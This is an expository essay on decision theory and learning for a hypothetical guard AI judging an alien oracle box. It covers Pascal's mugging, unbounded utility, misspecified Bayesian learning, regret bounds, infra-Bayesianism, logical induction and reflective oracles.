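In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complains that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, since he would happily give a random stranger's claim of such powers a probability below one in $10^{18}$. Likewise, an agent could reasonably give a promise of $2^{200}$ units of benefit a probability below $2^{-200}$, which makes the expected benefit less than one unit. But it can't give a promise of a googolplex units ($10^{10^{100}}$) a correspondingly small probability unless describing the promise takes something like $10^{100}$ bits, which it doesn't.

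Yudkowsky considers a "leverage penalty", based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. In a world with X people, only a few can be in a position to decide what happens to everyone, so the prior probability that you are one of them should be roughly 1/X. This penalty cancels the size of the promise, so the agent's response depends on how strong the mugger's evidence is.

But if a promise concerns a googolplex of people, no evidence can be strong enough. A hypothesis with a prior of $2^{-100}$ needs 100 bits of evidence to reach even odds, which Yudkowsky notes is easy to provide. A prior of one in a googolplex needs more than $10^{100}$ bits. In his story, the mugger tears open the sky and the agent still refuses to believe the offer. Later the agent also rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, which fit all the data, because they imply that there could be a googolplex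 of future people. In practice, the agent gives such claims a prior of zero. Yudkowsky finds this result unsatisfying but sees no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with the usual complexity penalty.

The aliens' box is a much milder case if the benefits stay on Earth. Helping ten billion people would lower the claim's probability by a factor of about $10^{10}$, or 33 bits. If the alternative is that the box answers by tossing coins, 33 correct answers offset that reduction, and collecting them takes less than a day and a half.

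*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they consider how far this would help him plan to avoid further muggings.

The trouble doesn't require a mugger. If a hypothesis n bits long has a weight of $2^{-n}$ and promises a payoff of $U_n$, the expected payoff contains the sum

$$\sum_{n} 2^{-n}\,U_n$$

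With $U_n = 4^n$, the terms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum has no finite value. A prior that falls faster doesn't solve the problem if a program can calculate how fast it falls. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers the largest value that any of the first x programs in a list can produce. Like the busy beaver function, this value repeatedly exceeds any computable function, so it becomes too large for the falling weights to offset. The paper concludes that, with such a prior, expected utilities converge for a computable utility function only if that function is bounded.

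De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, concludes that an agent like AIXI cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility is computable, unbounded and determined by what it observes. The hypotheses that cause this problem are all computable, so excluding non-computable worlds does not prevent it.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. Designers could exclude some computable worlds too, or let utility depend on more than observations, which might help. They could also use a non-computable utility function. For example, if the utility of a series of observations is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility.

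He thinks the simplest approach may be a bounded utility function. If utility is capped at $2^{50}$ units, the aliens' promise of $2^{200}$ counts for at most $2^{50}$. At a probability of $2^{-100}$, its expected value is at most $2^{-50}$, and the agent refuses. But this agent would also see no difference between two real benefits that both exceeded the limit.

### Exploiting an agent's known disbelief

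If an agent is known to reject oracles, people may also try to profit from its disbelief. Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky describes the following two attacks, which are inferences from how such agents make decisions.

In the first, someone offers bets on the box. If the agent is certain that the box tosses coins, it will accept any bet that pays slightly better than even odds when the next answer is wrong. Suppose it wins 11 units for a wrong answer and loses 10 for a right one, and the box always answers correctly. An agent with a prior of $2^{-60}$ for a genuine box loses 56 of these bets before it stops. An agent with a zero prior never stops. An agent that used M could learn that checks agree with the box, and at the cost of 20 bits assumed earlier it would stop after 16. (A gambler who could calculate M's predictions could do much better in the diagonal game.)

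The gambler doesn't need an oracle to win these bets. People can settle them only on answers they can check, so someone with a large ordinary computer would win just as often. Designers could forbid the agent to gamble, but it makes a similar bet whenever it acts on the assumption that the next answer will be unreliable.

The second attack uses the explanations that remain once oracles are excluded. Suppose an agent considers three explanations for the box's answers: the box tosses coins, it is an oracle, or the operator of a simulation is sending them in. The agent gives the oracle a prior of $2^{-60}$, the operator $2^{-100}$, and coin-tossing the remaining probability. After 150 correct answers, it is almost certain that the box is an oracle, and gives the operator a probability of about one in a trillion. A second agent starts with the same prior for the operator but gives the oracle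 zero. After the same answers, this agent is almost certain that there is an operator.

A swindler could then have the box print a message that promises rewards or threatens punishment in the world outside the simulation. The second agent already believes the part of the swindler's story that is hardest to accept. It might still doubt the promise, as Bostrom's Pascal did when he gave only a one in ten chance that a mugger with real powers would use them as agreed. The first agent is safer, but if its utility function is unbounded, a large promise could persuade it even at a probability of one in a trillion.

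This attack would be weaker against an agent that used M, because M also includes explanations without a hidden mind, such as a computer with a time limit. If these explanations have much more weight than the one involving the operator, the correct answers do little to support the swindler's story.

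## Learning without assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Non-computable physics would violate it for an agent that uses the universal prior M, but a buildable agent has the same problem even in a computable world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world performs far more computation than any agent inside it, so a workable set of hypotheses can't include an exact description of physical law. Theories that don't assume realizability are therefore useful whether or not physics is computable.

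### When every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false still shifts its belief toward the ones that predict best. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the usual measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth, and de Blanc uses it to compare models. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that, for repeated independent observations, the learner's belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy. A learner who thinks a coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time, when the truth is 65%, will settle on 60% and do little harm.

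Ties are more troublesome. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the example of a learner who believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Suppose the coin is actually fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four, so after h heads and t tails the odds are

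$$4^{\,h-t}$$

After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. The odds are then about $10^{60}$ to one in favor of one of the hypotheses, and which one is a matter of chance. In a long series of fair tosses, the lead switches repeatedly between heads and tails, so the learner will later become just as certain of the other hypothesis.

If the family of hypotheses is large enough, a learner's belief may never converge to the hypothesis closest to the truth, even when no other is equally close. In an example from *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, the closest hypothesis starts with substantial probability, but the learner's belief almost surely never converges to it. According to the 2014 paper, such a family contains so many bad hypotheses that one of them always has most of the learner's belief, although which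 one keeps changing.

Acting on beliefs creates another source of instability, because the agent's actions affect which data it sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes that Berk's classic 1966 convergence result describes beliefs once behaviour has settled but doesn't establish whether it will settle. Suppose an agent can consult the aliens' box in the morning or the afternoon. One hypothesis says that the box is right 90% of the time in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, and the other says the reverse. In fact it is right 40% of the time all day. An agent that believes the first hypothesis asks in the morning and gets results that fit the second much better. It then switches to the afternoon, where the results favour the first, and it keeps switching for ever.

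If the box is genuine, an agent with only computable hypotheses may not even have a closest hypothesis to settle on. It eventually replaces each time-limited stand-in with one that has a longer limit.

### Following the best expert

Prediction with expert advice does not require any hypothesis to be true. A learner has N experts, which may be people, programs or fixed rules. In each round it follows one of them, then sees each expert's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its total expected loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

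A standard method is to choose each expert with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is that expert's total loss so far and η is a fixed learning rate. The proof that this works is short:

1. Let W be the sum of $e^{-\eta L_i}$ over all experts. It starts at N.
2. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, a general inequality for bounded quantities shows that the round multiplies W by at most $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$.
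3. After T rounds, W is therefore at most $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$, where L is the learner's total expected loss.
4. W is also at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, because the best expert, with total loss L\*, contributes that much alone.

Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The right side is smallest when η is $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

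$$L - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 186, less than 2% of the number of rounds. A million experts would raise this bound only to about 263.

The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so the bound holds in a world with non-computable physics. The environment may even know the learner's probabilities, as long as it fixes each round's losses before the learner makes its random choice. Against the hostile hypercomputer that made the M-based player guess wrong every time, a learner with just two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", would on average make at most 589 more mistakes in a million rounds than the better of the two. One of them is right at least half the time, so the learner would average at most 500,589 mistakes, compared with the M-based player's million.

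Over 10,000 rounds with those two experts, the method guarantees a regret of at most 59 wrong guesses. This is close to the best possible result, because the earlier argument about coin tosses implies that no strategy can guarantee a regret below about 40.

The experts can also use methods that the learner couldn't represent. If one of them consults an oracle in private and shares only her forecasts, the learner will come to rely on her without needing a hypothesis about how she makes them. But if she doesn't share her forecasts, or nobody included her among the experts, the bound doesn't limit how much she can outperform the learner.

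Large losses weaken the guarantee. If the learner can lose 1,000 units in a single round instead of 1, the bound grows to about 186,000 units, which allows 186 disasters of that size. A deceptive adviser could give good advice for 9,999 rounds and ruinous advice in the last.

The method also requires the learner to see how every expert would have done. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain that regret then grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the comparison. For a million strategies, that factor is 1,000, whereas the square root of the logarithm is less than 4. For infinite classes of strategies, no such guarantee is possible.

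Actions with lasting effects are the most serious limitation. Suppose one expert recommends buying a box and another recommends refusing, and the aliens leave for good if Earth refuses on the first day. The learner refuses. From the second day on there is nothing to buy, so both experts lose the same amount in every round. The learner's regret never exceeds one round's loss, even though its refusal deprived Earth of every later benefit of the box. The regret bound still holds because it compares the learner's losses with what the other expert lost given the learner's refusal, not with what she would have lost if Earth had followed her from the start.

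It would be fairer to compare the learner with what each strategy would have achieved if the learner had used it throughout, but this standard can be impossible to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. For example, suppose a safe with 30 switches opens for only one of about a billion settings and gives no hints. Someone who knows the setting can open it on every attempt, but a learner needs about half a billion attempts, on average, to find the setting.

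### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Kosoy presented it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to handle reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, when realizability fails.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis Ψ is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the simplest version the set is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and any weighted average of its members. The value of a plan with payoff f is its expected payoff under the least favourable member:

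$$E_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} E_\mu[f]$$

The agent chooses the plan for which this worst-case value is highest. The sets represent Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for choosing one probability over another. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary uncertainty, which an agent can average over.

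Suppose a stream of bits has a 0 in every even position, and a halting oracle supplies the odd bits by reporting in turn whether each program halts. No program can print this stream, so no computable hypothesis that fixes every bit is true. But the hypothesis "even bits are 0, odd bits are anything" is the set of all distributions that make the even bits 0 with certainty. The true stream belongs to this set, and the rule that defines the set is computable because it ignores the odd bits.

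Suppose the agent can bet on each bit. A correct guess wins 1 unit, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing wins or loses nothing. For each possible guess on an odd bit, some member of the set makes that guess certain to be wrong, so guessing has a worst-case value of −1 and the agent passes. On an even bit, guessing 0 wins 1 unit under every member. Over 1,000 bits the agent is therefore sure to win 500 units, whatever the oracle reports.

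An agent usually has to learn which incomplete hypothesis is true. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), a forerunner of infra-Bayesianism, constructs a forecaster for this purpose. According to Kusum, the paper's main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the forecasts almost surely come to agree with every true incomplete hypothesis on a countable list.

Kusum's own theorem also limits the number of mistakes. Her hypotheses give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. For the stream above, both limits are 0 at even positions, and they are 0 and 1 at odd positions. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant, her predictor's forecasts miss the permitted range by more than ε at most

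$$\frac{(K+C)\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

times on average. If K + C is 50, the predictor gives an even bit more than a 10% chance of being 1 at most 1,732 times in the entire infinite stream. Her predictor needs a reflective oracle, although the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues means that the normalized version of M learns the even bits without one.

### Why the agent doesn't just take an average

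In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the distributions in such a set. Kosoy first raised the technical problem that it is unclear what the average should be when there are infinitely many dimensions.

Using an average also creates a practical problem. The natural average for the odd bits is a fair coin, and an agent that used it would accept the gambler's bets from earlier, which pay 11 units if the next answer is wrong and cost 10 if it is right. A gambler with a genuine oracle could then take the agent's money forever. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses every bet because each one might lose 10 units.

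However, worst-case reasoning needs a careful way to update. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair but knows nothing about the box's next answer. It can accept a bet that wins 11 units on heads and loses 10 on tails, which is worth 0.5 units on average. Before it decides, an observer who has seen both the coin and the answer announces whether they match, counting heads as "halts", and says that they do.

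If the agent simply applied Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set, some would now make tails certain, because the box might have answered "never halts". The worst case would be a loss of 10 units, so the agent would refuse the bet. It would also have refused after hearing "no match", so whatever the observer said, it would turn down a bet that it knew in advance to be good.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this, as Aryal and colleagues explain, by keeping a record of what the agent's plan would have earned in the cases that the observation ruled out. If the plan was to bet after either announcement, the values after "match" are:

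| | Box answers "halts" | Box answers "never halts" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 | −5 + 5.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 + 5.5 = 5.5 | −5 |

In each sum, the first number comes from the "match" case and the second from the "no match" case, each with a weight of one half. Betting has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to its original plan. If every set contains just one distribution, this method gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

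Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it is far from being able to protect a planet.

### How quickly such an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that plays many rounds. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for every action, and nature may choose any distribution from the true hypothesis's set, taking the whole history into account. Nothing requires nature's choices to be computable. If V is the best worst-case payoff per round under the true hypothesis, the regret after T rounds is

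$$R_T = T V - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff in round t. This compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within it. In the example of the safe, suppose the true hypothesis says only that the code could be anything and may change after every attempt. Knowing this guarantees nothing, so an agent that fails to open the safe has no regret.

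Several hypotheses on the list may be true at once. An agent with low regret for all of them does about as well, on average, as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the list also includes a true hypothesis about some of the odd bits, such as that the programs in certain positions never halt, the agent can learn to win bets on those bits as well.

One of their results concerns tasks that consist of repeated episodes, each with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions. Over T episodes, the regret is at most about

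$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, this bound grows tenfold, whereas an earlier one grew about 22-fold. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a more limited problem, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the agent's choice to the average outcome. A simple version of the algorithm repeats the same choice for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average doesn't fit its current picture of what can happen, it expands the picture. It does this conservatively, so it overestimates what its options guarantee, which leads it to try them. The regret of the simple version grows with $T^{2/3}$, and a refined version reduces this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can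 do much better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is a lower bound. Several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for any of them would also yield efficient methods for a huge range of problems that have no known efficient solution.

### What the worst-case rule leaves unprotected

Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but doesn't eliminate it, since some hypothesis on the list still has to be true. A single 1 in an even position would make "even bits are 0" false. A designer could add the hypothesis that each even bit has at least a 99% chance of being 0, whatever came before. This allows for occasional 1s and still guarantees 0.98 units per even bit. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the worst possible outcome.

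The agent in the stream example also gains nothing from the oracle. Someone who knew which programs halt would win 1,000 units from 1,000 bits, twice as much as the agent. To use the oracle, the agent needs a hypothesis that describes the oracle's benefits. For the aliens' box, the agent needs only the earlier rule of thumb that checks will agree with the box's answers. An incomplete hypothesis can state this rule and leave open the questions that nobody settles.

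An agent that chooses by worst-case value can miss large gains. Suppose its set allows any probability between 1/20 and 1/2 that a box is genuine, with the payoffs used earlier. Buying without an inspection has a worst-case value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5, so the agent refuses, even though buying would be worth 45 if the probability were 1/2. Paying 1 unit for an inspection has a worst-case value of 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent pays. But if the set also includes a probability of zero, the inspection's worst-case value is −1, and the agent refuses to inspect at any price. It then behaves exactly like an agent with a zero prior, even though its set still includes probabilities up to 1/2.

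Learning from repeated rounds can solve this problem if Earth has many boxes to inspect. The agent treats "some boxes are genuine" and "no boxes are genuine" as separate hypotheses, and an algorithm with low regret must do well if the first is true. It may waste a few fees finding out. The regret bounds offer little help if there is only one box and no second chance. They also assume that each episode restarts, so they don't protect an agent that makes an irreversible mistake while it is still learning.

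A mugger could also exploit the worst-case rule. If a set includes the possibility that he will punish refusal but not that he will punish payment, the worst case of refusing is the full punishment, however unlikely it seems, so the agent pays. Treating the mugger's story as a separate hypothesis with a tiny probability would reduce its influence, but an unbounded promise or threat would then cause the same trouble as before.

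### Probabilities for sentences about halting

Logical induction can represent the hypothesis that M leaves out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. The sentences can include "program 17 halts" and "there are infinitely many twin primes". The algorithm is designed to predict theorems before a slower process proves them one after another.

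The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

This condition prevents the market from permanently ruling out anything that the axioms can't refute. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most half of what remains each time. The trader can't lose more than a dollar, but could own any number of shares, each of which might still pay a dollar. The condition rules this out, so the price has to stay above some positive number.

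We can apply this to the aliens' box, which Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss. Add a new symbol B to the language, with B(n) meaning that the box answers "halts" for program n, and consider the sentence

$$\forall n\;\big(B(n) \leftrightarrow \text{program } n \text{ halts}\big)$$

The axioms don't otherwise constrain B, so they can't refute this sentence. "This box is an oracle" therefore has a positive limiting probability. Another of their theorems shows that this probability is at least $C \cdot 2^{-\kappa}$, where κ measures the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed constant. The hypothesis's prior may be tiny, but it is positive, and the agent can update on the box's answers because a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after it conditions on a sentence consistent with its axioms.

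A related theorem covers hypotheses that take infinitely many sentences to state, as long as a program can list the sentences and they don't contradict one another or the axioms. It seems to cover even the device on which Dai's set-theoretic prior failed. By Tarski's theorem, no single sentence of set theory can define what such a device does. But with a new symbol for the device, a program can list one sentence for each statement of set theory that doesn't mention the device, saying that the device prints "true" exactly when that statement holds. If the axioms of set theory are consistent, so is this list, and the claim that the device is always right then has a positive limiting probability.

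The agent can believe that the box is right without knowing which answers are right. If a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, the limiting probability that it halts stays above zero. The theorem guarantees a positive probability for the claim that the box agrees with the facts about halting, whatever they are. It doesn't guarantee one for the true list of answers, because no program can enumerate the programs that never halt.

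Logical inductors learn a good deal about which programs halt. If a program can quickly write down a series of programs that all halt, the inductor learns by about day n to expect the n-th program to halt, even if running that program would take far longer. It also learns to recognize a series of programs that provably never halt.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the limiting probabilities, which they call $\mathbb{P}_\infty$, with M. For a series of new symbols that stand for the bits of a data stream, they prove that

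$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) > C \cdot M(x)$$

for some positive constant C and every finite string x. So $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ dominates M, and they also prove that M doesn't dominate $\mathbb{P}_\infty$. One difference concerns Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A completion of these axioms settles every arithmetical statement without contradiction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, notes that $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives positive probability to the sequences that encode completions, while M does not. If M did, a program supplied with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing a completion, which is impossible.

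This doesn't make $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ the best possible prior. It is limit computable, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* also proves that no limit computable prior dominates all other limit computable priors.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. An algorithm that set every probability to zero on day 23 would still count as a logical inductor if it behaved properly on all but finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, converges slowly and doesn't make decisions. A guard AI could use it to estimate the probability that the box is genuine, but would need another theory to decide whether to buy. Nothing guarantees that the estimate will be good by the time the aliens want an answer.

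### Agents that have to predict one another

The guard AI and the aliens are trying to predict each other, which can undermine realizability even without strange physics. If each side's best strategy depends on predicting the other side's, that strategy may fall outside the class the other side considers. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it means finding a large class of strategies that also includes the best responses of Bayesian players who believe that everyone else's strategy belongs to the class.

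Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use a reflective oracle to construct such a class in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The usual obstacle is a program that queries an oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce and then produces the other, which makes any fixed answer wrong. A reflective oracle may answer at random in such borderline cases, and here it gives each answer with probability one half. The program then produces each output half the time, so the two are equally likely and neither answer is wrong.

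Their class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. They also construct strategies with which players learn to play almost optimally against one another in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at first. These strategies use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

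This class is larger than the computable strategies, but its members can still be listed, so it leaves most strategies out. It also may not include the aliens' box. For a program that never halts, a reflective oracle may give any answer consistent with its other answers, so it need not reveal that the program runs for ever. Kusum's result about incomplete hypotheses helps here, because her predictor can still learn a rule about the even bits when the odd bits come from outside the class. Her predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, meaning that when it repeatedly gives probabilities close to 70%, about 70% of those bits are 1.

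Wyeth and colleagues call their result a general solution to the grain of truth problem, and say that programs can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Despite this progress, Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open, because they want a class that is both general and natural. Their caution seems justified for a guard AI that could be built, because an agent that approximates a limit-computable strategy never knows whether its estimates have settled. It has to respond to its opponents without knowing this.

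### Which harms each framework limits

None of these frameworks specifies what an agent's goal means after an ontological crisis. Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its actions and observations, and Wyeth and colleagues include the reward in the observation itself. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "there are captives in the box" if its language had words for captives, but it wouldn't find a translation if new physics made those words obsolete. The other harms depend on what the designers include and how much time the agent has to learn.

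| Harm | Expert advice | Infra-Bayesianism | Logical induction | Reflective oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed evidence | Limited if some expert trusts the box | Limited if a true hypothesis covers the checks | Limited eventually, since "the box is an oracle" keeps a positive probability | Limited for patterns that a program with the oracle can compute |
| Bad bets | Limited over many small rounds, but not for choices with lasting effects | Limited by the worst case under a true hypothesis, at the price of refusing some good bets | Not addressed, because it makes no decisions | Limited in the long run against players in the class |
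| Broken goals | Not addressed | Not addressed | Can express claims about unobserved things, but doesn't translate goals | Not addressed |
| Fraud | Experts with bad records lose influence, but a late betrayal can still be ruinous | Limited if the hypotheses allow for dishonest sellers, though one-sided threats may work | No protection by any particular date | Limited in the long run if the seller's strategy is in the class |
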